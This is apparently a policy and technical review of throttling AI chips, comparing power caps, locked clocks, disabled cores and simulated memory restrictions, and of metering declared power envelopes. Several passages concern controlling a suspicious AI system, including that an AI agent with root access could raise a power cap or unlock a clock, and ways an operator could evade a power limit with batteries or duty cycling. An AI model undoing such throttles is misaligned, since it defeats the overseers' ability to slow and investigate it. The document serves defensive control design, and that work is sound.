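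The assumption behind these figures favors the operator, because cost can fall without any drop in the amount of computation needed. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Hardware has also become cheaper. They say that the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing, which implies that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost of a given score falls about 8.5-fold a year, and a halved computing rate lasts nearly four months instead of three. A halved power limit would still last only about three months, because the operator also gains from chips that do more operations per watt. If falling profit margins explain much of the remaining drop in cost, both limits would last longer. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models,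 not of training them, so the figures apply to a reduced mode for a deployed system and not to a cap on training.

A system throttled to a fixed 50% of its original rate stays about three months behind its unthrottled competitors, because they become more efficient at the same time as it does. The limit therefore delays the growth of its output but does not cap it. To hold output of a given quality constant, a regulator would have to tighten the limit 13-fold every year, so a system allowed 50% of its original rate now would be allowed about 4% in a year.

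Koopmanschap and Barten expect agreements on AI to need lower thresholds as algorithms improve, but they find that smaller sites are harder to detect. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s by its cooling towers or large chillers, unless someone has tried to hide it. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. If the 13-fold trend holds, work that occupies 10,000 H100s this year will fit on about 770 next year.

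### Who wants reduced modes, and for what

Proposed international agreements mostly focus on total computation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, only two would limit a chip's computing rate or number format, and Aaron Scher is the lead author of both. Five would limit how fast chips can exchange data, and four include switches for turning chips off. The survey separately lists the speed limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose, as thresholds that a country or company may not cross rather than as a way to slow existing chips.

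A reduced mode could still help enforce a limit on total computation. If an inspector can confirm that a site's computing rate never exceeds r operations per second, the site cannot have done more than r × t operations in t seconds. Sixteen H100s can do roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so they would need about two years at full speed, or four at half speed, to reach the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Their draft already uses this kind of reasoning, since it would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. But it also has to stop an operator from spreading one training run across several such groups.

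In the United States, the debate in 2026 has been about how fast AI capability grows. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. There is little agreement on how to do this, and Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in November that no one yet knows what pacing means or how it would work.

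Most of the detailed ideas would not slow any chip. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models;
- minimum shares of computation for serving outside customers and for openly published safety research, for example 70% and 25%, which would leave 5% for everything else;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
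- a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors.

The second and third ideas limit what the chips are used for, which a clock or power reading cannot show. A company could run every chip at half speed and still use all of them to build its next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors. The limit is a waiting period. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. Such a delay is easy to measure, but an inspector would still have to confirm that nobody used the model in the meantime.

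A clause in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the closest any bill in Congress comes to a reduced mode. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Computation is one of those inputs, so the centre could in principle order a company to do its research at a reduced computing rate. Of two rival bills, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards but would also let the government block dangerous models.

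Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, it would fall about 47-fold in that time, so any figure for computation that Congress wrote into the bill now would be badly out of date. The draft avoids this by leaving the number to the centre.

The bill's emergency powers would apply almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes them as "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Stopping a model is drastic when the evidence is unclear, and a reduced mode is most useful in incident response. Ma and Forzani argue that a full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but also halts harmless work on the same chips.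 A throttle allows a response proportionate to the suspicion. Someone still has to notice the suspicious behaviour, a problem Ma and Forzani leave to other researchers.

The objections to throttling are also weaker in an emergency. The mode would last for hours or days, which is too short for efficiency improvements to offset it or for an operator to easily buy and install thousands of chips, although it might rent some. Throttling would also give investigators time. If they need two days to find out what a group of agents is doing, and the agents would finish in one day at full speed, halving the computing rate would be just enough, provided that computation takes up all of the agents' time. If the agents would spend a quarter of that day waiting, the operator would have to cut the rate to 43% of full speed. The order would have to set that rate for all the machines the agents can reach,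 in a stated number format and for both prefill and decode. A limit in watts could not guarantee that rate, because the same power cap slows some programs far more than others.

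## Choosing the throttle

An operator can slow an AI chip by capping its power, locking its clock at a low rate, switching off some of its computing cores, or restricting the memory system that supplies them with data. Power caps and locked clocks work on chips already in data centres. Software can keep a program off some of the cores, but the proposed memory restrictions would need new chips. The choice depends mainly on which phase of a language model's work, prefill or decode, the operator has to slow, because the two rely on different parts of the chip.

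### Why decode loses little when the clock falls

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do about one multiplication and one addition with each. It can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

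Slowing the cores lowers the arithmetic rate but leaves memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives from memory) mostly unchanged, because the memory runs on a separate clock.

An H200 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second on two-byte numbers and can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second. When a model with 8 billion two-byte weights runs on this chip and decodes one token at a time, fetching the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. Halving the clock doubles only the arithmetic time, so each token still takes 3.3 milliseconds.

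In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it still fetches the weights once, in 3.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 66 milliseconds. Halving the clock raises that to 133 milliseconds. These figures assume peak rates and leave out the work of relating each token to the text before it.

Decode becomes more like prefill when a server generates many answers at once, because each fetch of the weights then serves the whole batch. In the example, arithmetic takes as long as memory access at about 206 answers per batch, or about 103 if the clock runs at half speed. In a simulation in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), arithmetic also became the limit on decode once the clock was low enough. A clock limit can therefore slow a busy service while barely affecting a quiet one.

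### What a power cap does

Researchers at the Erlangen computing centre capped H100s and H200s while the chips ran Llama 3 8B, a model of the size used in the example. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) gives the output per GPU, with prefill and decode combined:

| Power cap | H100, tokens per second | H200, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 2,191 (100%) | 2,418 (100%) |
| 600 W | 2,155 (98%) | 2,290 (95%) |
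| 500 W | 2,028 (93%) | 2,064 (85%) |
| 400 W | 1,833 (84%) | 1,804 (75%) |
| 300 W | 1,473 (67%) | 1,255 (52%) |
| 200 W | 781 (36%) | 572 (24%) |

To halve the output, an operator would need to cap the H200 at about 300 watts and the H100 at about 250, well under half of their 700-watt rating. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts reduced output only a little. Lowering it by a third, from 300 to 200 watts, reduced output by 47% on the H100 and 54% on the H200, so speed falls faster than power at that end of the range. Training followed a similar pattern, with the H100 keeping 82% of its full training speed at 400 watts and the H200 keeping 65%.

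Three other papers measured the two phases separately. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) tested AMD's MI300X. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100 and H200.

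| GPU and work | Change in cap | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X, prefill | 750 to 400 W | Up to 44% | Jiang and colleagues |
| MI300X, decode | 750 to 400 W | 23–33% | Jiang and colleagues |
| H200, decode, one answer at a time | 700 to 280 W | Less than 2% | *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* |
| H200, decode, many long answers at once | 700 to 280 W | Up to 44% | *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* |
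| RTX PRO 6000, one request at a time, mostly decode | 600 to 400 W | None (48 tokens per second from two GPUs) | Luo and colleagues |
| RTX PRO 6000, same work | 400 to 300 W | 68% (to about 15 tokens per second) | Luo and colleagues |
| B200, decode | No cap to 430 W | Little | Kim and colleagues |
| B200, same work | No cap to 350 W | 36% | Kim and colleagues |

The H200 drew only 150 to 215 watts while generating a single answer of about 1,000 tokens, so even the lowest power cap had no effect. When it generated many long answers at once, it drew close to 700 watts with some models, and the cap took effect.

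AMD's MI300X may lose more decode speed because it also slows its memory. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, the chip's memory clock changed with the power limit while it trained image models, whereas NVIDIA's chips keep theirs fixed. Whenever the researchers capped the MI300X below 400 watts, it drew more power than the cap allowed, so 400 watts was the lowest cap they could rely on.

The Blackwell results show how hard it is to choose a power cap for a given speed. Lowering the RTX PRO 6000's cap by the first 200 watts did not affect its speed, but lowering it by another 100 removed two-thirds of it. An operator ordered to run at half speed would have to find the right cap between 300 and 400 watts by experiment.

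That number would soon be out of date. Kim and colleagues found that the drop-off point depends on the model, its number format and the software that serves it, so they repeat their calibration, which takes about an hour, after any change. For the same model, an early version of the calibration recommended anything from a cap at 79% of the GPU's usual power draw to no cap at all, because the curve above the drop-off is so flat that small measurement errors change the estimate a lot.

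How often a power cap limits a GPU also depends on the kind of request. On a B200 serving chat-like requests, one cap limited the decode GPU 94–99% of the time. With many AI agents calling tools, the same cap limited it only 13–24% of the time. A power cap may therefore restrain large groups of agents less than it restrains a chatbot, which matters if those groups are a regulator's main worry.

Companies tune power caps to lose as little speed as possible. NVIDIA sells a preset called Max-Q and reports that it saves 9–12% of a data centre's power while reducing performance by 2–3%. Kim and colleagues measured similar figures for it on one model. They also tested a controller developed by the company they work for. At its deepest setting, the GPUs used 32% less power on agent-style work and took 6.6% longer to respond. Their comparison with NVIDIA's preset needs some caution because of that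 affiliation, but the result fits the other measurements.

### What a locked clock does

A locked clock, unlike a power cap, slows the cores even when the chip is drawing little power. Training slows almost in proportion to the clock. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 on A100s, whose top clock rate is 1,410 MHz. At 1,290 MHz, training took 5% longer and used 9% less energy. At 1,170 MHz, it took 18% longer and used 22% less.

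Prefill should respond in much the same way, because it also consists mainly of large matrix multiplications. In *DualScale*, Basit, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe prefill as highly sensitive to the clock and decode as less so. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on 16 H100s, with separate GPUs for the two phases, and adjusted the clock as often as every processing step. Together with a better allocation of GPUs, this cut energy use by up to 39% in prefill and 48% in decode while meeting response-time targets.

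The evidence on how lower clock speeds affect decode is mixed. In the H200 tests, locking the clock at 780 MHz instead of 1,980 MHz slowed decode by about 1% or less in nearly every case with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Locking it at 1,590 MHz, a fifth below the maximum, changed decode speed by a median of less than 0.1% across all lengths and batch sizes. An operator could declare that reduction and lose almost no decode speed.

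On the B200, by contrast, a low clock lock reduced decode output by 31–33% and decode power by 37%. Kim and colleagues do not publish the clock rate they used. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap between the two GPUs. The H200 ran its software in a simple mode that left the GPU idle more than half the time while the main processor prepared the next step, so slower cores filled the idle time. The B200 ran production software with enough requests to keep it saturated. A large commercial service looks more like the B200 test, so a low enough clock would probably slow its decode too, though by less than its prefill.

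Kim and colleagues count that loss of output against clock locking because they want to save energy without slowing the service, but a reduced mode is meant to lower output. A clock lock can also slow a chip more than a power cap can. An H100 can be locked as low as 345 MHz, about a sixth of its maximum clock rate, which would reduce its peak arithmetic rate by 83%. Power falls by less. On the H200, a fivefold reduction in clock rate lowered power during decode by only about a third, because memory and leakage draw power at any clock rate.

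### Switching off cores

A B200 has 148 computing cores, and switching off half of them halves its peak arithmetic rate. The effect on decode depends on how many cores the chip needs to use its full memory bandwidth, because each core can have only a limited number of memory requests in progress.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM*, measured how many cores a GPU needs to reach 80% of its memory bandwidth. A B200 needed 72, about half its cores, while the A6000, an older card with much slower memory, needed only 16 (19%). Switching off the other half of the B200's cores would therefore slow decode by about a fifth and prefill by up to half. This method slows decode more easily on newer chips with faster memory, although the operator still has to switch off more than half the cores for a deep cut.

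Removing the first few cores slows a program the least. *Nexus* (2025) reports sharply diminishing returns in both phases as a program gets more cores, so removing a few should reduce its speed by a smaller percentage than its core count.

Software can already apply this throttle to one program at a time. *EAServe* (2026) uses a tool called libsmctrl that confines a program to chosen cores and leaves the rest to others. An operator could slow a suspicious agent this way without slowing other customers on the same GPU. The control is imprecise, though, because all the programs still share the memory. In the *Nexus* tests, a decode job that kept the same cores took 36% longer when a neighbouring prefill job worked through a context of 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000.

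### Restricting the memory system

Ma and Forzani, with their Princeton colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, looked for a throttle that would slow AI work more than other work. They simulated an A100 running matrix multiplications with the dimensions used in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They reduced ten properties of the memory system, one at a time, to as little as an eighth of normal, or lengthened delays up to eightfold.

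Data moves from the main memory to the L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory that all the cores use. It then crosses the interconnect, the chip's internal network, to a core's own small "shared memory". The table gives the loss of speed at the deepest cut. A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long.

| Restriction | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% | No |
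| Cache clock | 70% | 30% | No |
| Main memory clock | 60% | 68% | No |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | Yes |
| Main memory delay | 12% | 36% | No |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% | Yes |
| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | Yes |
| Width of main memory connection | 34% | 51% | No |
| Cache size, by removing sets | 71% | 1% | No |
| Cache size, by removing ways | 80% | 3% | Yes |

Prefill performs worse with a smaller cache because its cores use the same data repeatedly and must go back to main memory for whatever no longer fits. Decode uses most of its data only once, so it gains little from the cache. In Han and colleagues' analysis of a 175-billion-weight model, shrinking the cache to one-sixteenth of its size made prefill read up to four times as much from main memory but barely changed how much decode read.

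Delays have the opposite effect. During prefill, a core has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits for data, but during decode it has few, so it stands idle for most of the added delay.

Slowing the interconnect clock was the strongest single measure against prefill. Ma and Forzani accept clock scaling as a valid coarse throttle, and it could use the DVFS circuits already in GPUs, but they left it out of their final four measures because a slower clock affects every kind of program. They also rejected one method of shrinking the cache. A cache consists of many sets, each with a fixed number of slots called ways, and it can be shrunk by removing either. They rejected removing sets because, unlike removing ways, it changes where data goes and can crowd it into a few places, so speed did not fall steadily as more sets were removed.

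All four chosen throttles would add very little circuitry. Ma and Forzani count the additions in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Limiting the cache's ways takes 5,120 flip-flops, limiting its response rate takes 10,400, and delaying its requests takes 10,680. The limit on shared memory needs no flip-flops, only some extra logic. A flip-flop uses at most a few dozen transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion.

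To test the side effects, the researchers applied the same cuts to six programs that do not run language models, including scientific and graphics work. The three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than the AI work. So did the shared-memory limit, except for one physics program that relies heavily on that memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. Even the cuts that mainly slow AI work cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one on the same chip.

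Two restrictions together usually slow a system less than their separate effects would suggest. If each halves the speed and they act independently, a quarter of the speed should remain. For most pairs, more than a quarter remained because one bottleneck masked the other's effect. A few pairs reinforced each other, such as a smaller cache and slower main memory during prefill.

The main weakness of these results is that they come from a simulation of one chip, two generations older than the B200. Ma and Forzani expect the same trends on newer GPUs but not the same figures. They also argue that software cannot get around the restrictions, since the programs they tested already adapt well to whatever hardware they have. Their data suggest a possible exception, because the cache delay that slows decode loses its effect as batches grow, and prefill-type restrictions have the larger effect beyond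 a point somewhere between 512 and 1,024 answers per batch. An operator with enough users and memory could therefore avoid part of the delay by using larger batches, unless the throttle combined both types of restriction.

Long contexts might also weaken the effect of the cache delay. In decode, the step that looks back over earlier text was much less sensitive to the delay than the matrix multiplications were. This step was only a small part of the work in the simulation, which used contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but its share grows with the length of the text, and AI agents often work with much longer contexts.

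### How quickly each throttle acts

GPUs take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to change their clock rate, according to *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025), whereas ordinary processors take a few milliseconds at most. A power cap can need longer to take effect. When Jiang and colleagues cut an MI300X's power limit by 47%, the chip took time to reach the new limit, and they built a wait of hundreds of milliseconds into their system. The software that confines a program to certain cores can change its settings in under a microsecond.

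The simulated memory throttles switch in one clock cycle, but the workload's speed takes longer to settle. In prefill, settling took about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory limit, 5,000 to 7,000 with the response-rate limit and 80,000 with the smaller cache, where old data stays until new data replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, which is nearly 900 times too long, but they probably meant microseconds.

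These differences probably won't matter much in an emergency. A system that writes 48 tokens per second produces about five in a tenth of a second, and people take far longer than that to notice a problem and decide to act. Ma and Forzani expect that even with an automatic trigger, the chip would spend most of its response time checking the cryptographic signature on the order.

### Who can lift the throttle

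An AI agent that gained root access could raise a power cap or unlock a clock, just as the operator can. The limit on a program's cores is also a software setting. A manufacturer could disable cores permanently, but the chip could then never return to full speed.

Some power-management software is designed to lift the throttle automatically. Kim and colleagues' controller measures how long users wait for each token and, if the wait exceeds the service's target, relaxes the cap or clock limit until the service recovers. This never happened in their recorded tests, but a reduced mode that actually slowed the service would probably trigger this response. An operator would have to disable such features before declaring the mode.

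The memory throttles would be harder to undo because they would have no software interface. Ma and Forzani assume an attacker may be an AI model with broad control of the machine or a person with physical access to the chip, but that neither can alter the chip's internal circuits. They do not show how to guarantee this. Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the mechanisms that treaties most need and that are furthest from ready.

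Who or what would give the order to throttle is also unsettled. Ma and Forzani outline two possibilities. A circuit on the chip could judge the model's behaviour, which would require major advances in understanding how models work internally. Or an outside authority could send a signed command, which an attacker might block before it reaches the chip.

Ansari describes a design by Petrie that suggests a way around the blocked command. Thousands of small circuits would each check a signed licence before letting essential parts of the chip run. Combined with a throttle, the licence could make slow operation the default, so blocking the signal would keep the chip slow. The operator and the inspector would still have to agree on who holds the signing key, and they would need a way to confirm from outside that the throttle was on.

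### Matching the throttle to the purpose

Where nothing on the machines needs to keep running, switching them off is simpler than any of these. Otherwise the choice depends on what has to slow down and who might resist:

| Purpose | Throttle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a site within a power limit | Power cap on every GPU | The work may hardly slow down |
| Slow training or prefill | Locked clock | Anyone with root access can unlock it |
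| Slow decode on existing chips | Very low locked clock, tested at the service's usual batch size | Prefill slows even more |
| Slow a suspicious system within a second | Low locked clock on every GPU it can reach | Harmless work on those GPUs slows too |
| Slow one program on a shared GPU | Software limit on its cores | Programs still compete for memory |
| Slow AI work but spare other programs on the chip | Smaller cache for prefill, longer cache delay for decode | Tested only in simulation |
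| Slow a system whose operator or AI model may resist | Memory restriction built into the chip, under an outside party's key | Needs new chips and an agreed authority to give the order |

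## Declaring a power envelope and metering it

A power cap slows some programs very little, but an inspector can check it with an electricity meter, without access to the operator's software. The operator first has to declare a power envelope, which is the most power that a specified set of machines may draw, averaged over a stated interval. The closest working example comes from electricity grids, where data centres have begun to promise utilities that they will use less power when supplies run short.

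### Power cuts that data centres already promise

OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that will need about 3,200 megawatts. In July 2026 it agreed to cut up to 1,000 megawatts of that when demand is high, according to the local utility, Georgia Power (2026). The 25-year agreement lets the utility reduce the energy it delivers. The state regulator approved the supply contract in August, as Pattanaik (2026) reported in *Georgia Power’s supply contract with OpenAI gets regulatory nod*.

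On 2 November, OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* extended the idea to the company's future US campuses. The terms will vary by site. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) quotes the company's plan to agree with utilities on "how much demand can be reduced, how quickly and for how long". By March, Google had already signed contracts with several US utilities for a total of 1,000 megawatts of such cuts, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026).

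In September, Google, NVIDIA and the software company Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance, which launched with 18 members, including Anthropic. It wants faster grid connections for data centres that can reduce their demand, as Emerald AI's chief executive explained in *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026). The alliance accepts reductions from slower computing, batteries or on-site generators, but the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator that wants to limit computing.

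In August PJM, the grid operator for 13 US states and Washington, D.C., asked federal regulators to let it impose power cuts on some new data centres before it calls on the customers it pays to use less. The rule would apply to new sites of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM would pay these sites half of an existing penalty rate. It would also keep a register of every site of that size, recording its location, power draw and whether it has its own supply.

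There is no standard contract yet. In June 2026, Trabish reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines.

### What happened when AI clusters cut their power

Emerald AI sells software that adjusts a data centre's power use, and has tested it on working clusters. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes a test in Phoenix in May 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) describes two more, in London and in Ashburn, Virginia.

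| Test | Machines | Cut | Duration | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 A100s | 25% below average load | 3 hours, with 15-minute ramps | Every job stayed within its agreed slowdown |
| London | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs (130 kW) | 10–40% | 2–10 hours | Top-priority jobs kept nearly full speed |
| London, emergency drill | Same | About 30% | Reached within 40 seconds | Critical jobs kept their guaranteed speed in similar drills |
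| Ashburn | 80 H100s (60 kW) | Each GPU capped at 375 W | 3 hours, after a 15-minute ramp | Answers began about 30 milliseconds later |

The company's staff led the research, but outsiders set the power targets. In Phoenix, the local utilities set them. In London, Britain's National Grid and a US research institute sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. These requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them.

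Each job in Phoenix belonged to a tier that limited its slowdown over three to six hours to 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On 1 May the software achieved a 25% cut in power by pausing some jobs and giving others fewer GPUs, without capping the GPUs' power. On 3 May it achieved the same cut by capping the GPUs' power and pausing some jobs. A meter on the cluster would have shown the same cut on both days, although no cap slowed the GPUs still in use on 1 May.

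The software is designed to protect important jobs, which makes it a poor model for a compute limit. An operator could give top priority to the AI system that a regulator wanted to slow, and achieve the whole power reduction by pausing other work. The machines running that system therefore need their own power envelope.

That envelope has to cover any other machines the system could use. When the Ashburn cluster slowed down, software sent some of its requests to an identical cluster in Chicago. Chicago's power draw rose by 3.1 kilowatts, and its output rose by as much as Ashburn's fell. A short reduction may also delay the computation rather than reduce it. The London controller, for example, postponed flexible jobs until after the cut.

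### A ceiling instead of a baseline

Grid schemes usually pay customers for electricity they don't use. Nobody can meter that, so the grid operator estimates a baseline, the power the customer would have drawn if it hadn't been asked to cut back, and subtracts the metered power. In Phoenix, the baseline was the cluster's average load and the target was a 25% cut. A cluster that averaged 100 kilowatts would have had to drop to 75. If its operator had run extra jobs beforehand and raised the average to 120, it could have met the target at 90.

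A promise to cut a set number of megawatts can be ambiguous too. Suppose the Georgia campus is drawing 2,500 megawatts when the utility asks for the full 1,000-megawatt cut. The contract has to specify whether the campus must drop to 1,500 megawatts or only to 2,200, which is 1,000 below its expected maximum.

A compute limit can avoid the estimate by setting a ceiling on power draw. The inspector then only has to compare the meter reading with the declared number, whatever the machines drew the day before. Some grid contracts already do this by requiring the customer to drop to an agreed level.

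A ceiling has no effect on machines that already draw less power than it allows. A regulator that wants to slow machines down therefore has to know their usual draw when it sets the ceiling. This requires some of the same historical data as a baseline, but the regulator has to look at it only once.

### What the operator has to declare

The table gives an example for 1,000 accelerators in servers that hold four each.

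| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 accelerators rated at 700 watts, in 250 servers listed by serial number |
| Electrical boundary | The cables supplying those servers, after any battery or generator |
| Levels | Normal: 700 kW for the accelerators. Reduced: 420 kW. Each with a stated allowance for the rest of the servers |
| Averaging interval | One minute |
| Time to reach a level | Two minutes from the order |
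| Tolerance | 1%, the meter's stated error |
| Exceptions | Repairs notified in advance; a missing reading counts as full power |

A battery can hide part of a site's power draw from a utility meter that is working correctly. If the accelerators draw their full 700 kilowatts and a battery supplies 280 of them, the utility's meter shows 420. Doing this for three hours takes 840 kilowatt-hours of storage. The operator later has to recharge the battery, so the energy appears in the utility's total for the week. Energy from a generator on the site never appears there. The inspector's meter therefore has to sit between the accelerators and every source of power.

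If the power limit applies to an average over a long interval, an operator can comply while alternating between full speed and idling. Suppose the limit is 420 watts per accelerator, averaged over an hour, and an idle accelerator draws 70 watts. The operator can run at 700 watts for 33 minutes and idle for the other 27. An AI system that needs half an hour to do something harmful could do it at full speed. If the interval is very short, normal work could break the limit, because accelerators can exceed their rated power for a few milliseconds. A one-minute interval smooths out these bursts and leaves little room for alternating.

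**Time to reach a level.** The London drill shows that a cluster can shed 30% of its load in 40 seconds, but confirming such a cut requires fast enough meters, and the rack meters there gave a reading every 20 seconds or every minute. A large campus may also have to reduce its load more gradually to protect the grid. The Phoenix utilities asked for 15-minute ramps down and up, and for the cluster to stay below its earlier load when the cut ended. A regulator that wants a fast throttle at such a site would first have to agree on the ramp with the utility.

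With a meter accurate to within 1% and a 420-kilowatt ceiling, a reading above 424.2 kilowatts proves a breach and a reading below 415.8 proves compliance. Readings in between prove neither, so the declaration has to specify whether they count as breaches. If they do, the operator has to aim below 415.8 kilowatts, and probably lower still, because it can't control power exactly either. Emerald AI's model of the Phoenix cluster predicted power with a typical error of 4.5%.

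Meters fail and servers need repairs, so the power record can have gaps even when the operator is complying. Counting the servers as running at full power during each gap gives the operator a reason to keep gaps short. The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, similarly counts unmetered equipment at the maximum power listed in its specifications.

### How accurate a GPU's own sensor is

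A recent NVIDIA GPU measures its power with shunt resistors, small resistors of known value on its circuit card. Current through a resistor produces a small voltage, which the card uses to calculate the current and then the power.

NVIDIA's documentation gives the error in its GPUs' power readings as ±5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 of the company's GPUs and checked the readings from about 20 against an external meter. The error grew with power draw and was within about ±5% for most cards, which is ±35 watts on a GPU drawing 700 watts.

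On any one card, the reading rose almost exactly in step with the true power. An inspector can therefore trust a comparison of one card's readings at different times more than a comparison between cards. The size of the error followed no clear pattern by model or manufacturer.

The A100 and H100 also measure their power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues ran a program on an A100 whose power rose and fell every 100 milliseconds. The energy measurements varied with the part of the cycle the sensor caught, with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays to shift the program relative to the sensor reduced this to below 5%. Over a one-minute interval the sensor takes about 600 measurements, so the errors should cancel out for most work, but not for a program whose power cycle matches the sensor's.

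The way software collects the readings can add more error than the sensor does. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 small image-recognition models on a server with four H100s and a calibrated external meter. They set NVIDIA's command-line tool to take ten readings a second, but got ten or fewer in total in 39% of the training passes, which averaged about 12 seconds. The correlation between the tool's measurements and the external meter's was only 0.64 for single passes, but 0.99 for full training runs. It was also 0.99 for single passes when the researchers called NVIDIA's underlying software library directly.

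A running total of energy avoids most of these gaps. NVIDIA's library provides one for each GPU, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it in preference to the power readings, which are averages over one second. The average power over an interval is

P = (E₂ − E₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

where E₁ and E₂ are the energy totals in joules at times t₁ and t₂. An accelerator that keeps to 420 watts adds 25,200 joules a minute. If the software misses a reading, the next one still includes the energy used in the meantime. The total probably shares the sensor's 5% error, so it corrects only the timing.

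AMD's MI250X also keeps an energy total, which it updates every millisecond, while its power reading is a running average over a period that AMD does not document. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, reports that built-in sensors are so slow that researchers often run their test programs far longer than they would otherwise need to, just to collect enough readings. Built-in sensors are fast enough for an envelope averaged over a minute.

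### From the server to the utility connection

A meter further from the chip covers more equipment and is easier for an outsider to control, but gives less information about any one accelerator. The feeder in this table is the cable that supplies a row or hall of racks.

| Place | Typical error | Time between readings | What it misses | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU card | About 5% | 0.1–1 second | The rest of the server | Operator |
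| Server board | 1–5% on two AMD supercomputers | 0.1–1 second | Power lost before the board; outside cooling | Operator |
| Rack | Depends on the meter | 20–60 seconds in London | Cooling and network equipment elsewhere | Data-centre company |
| Feeder | 1–2% with a good meter | 1 second or less | Machines on other feeders | Data-centre company, or the inspector |
| Utility connection | 1% or better | Often 15 minutes | Batteries and generators on the site | Utility |

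*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sensors on server boards were accurate to within 5% on the Frontier supercomputer and 1% on a newer system called Portage. These sensors read slightly higher than the chips' own because they measure power before the final voltage conversion, which loses some of it. On Portage, two of the four chips in each server also share a supply line with network cards, which add a constant load of about 30 watts to those chips' readings. An inspector who didn't know the wiring could mistake this for extra computing.

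The parts of a server other than its accelerators also use a lot of power. In Kocher and colleagues' server, 783 watts of the idle power draw did not appear in the readings for the GPUs, processors and memory. An additional accelerator would draw less than that at full power. Luo and colleagues list the sources of a gap like this in their own server, including fans, power supplies, storage and losses from converting voltages.

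An operator can declare the gap as a fixed allowance only if it is steady enough. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared two NVIDIA cards' readings with those of an external meter on the server. The card and meter readings rose together almost perfectly, with a constant difference that reflected the power used by the rest of the machine. But the programs in that study kept the GPUs busy and the rest of the server steady. When Kocher and colleagues ran a stress test on the processors and memory, the unexplained power rose from 783 to 941 watts.

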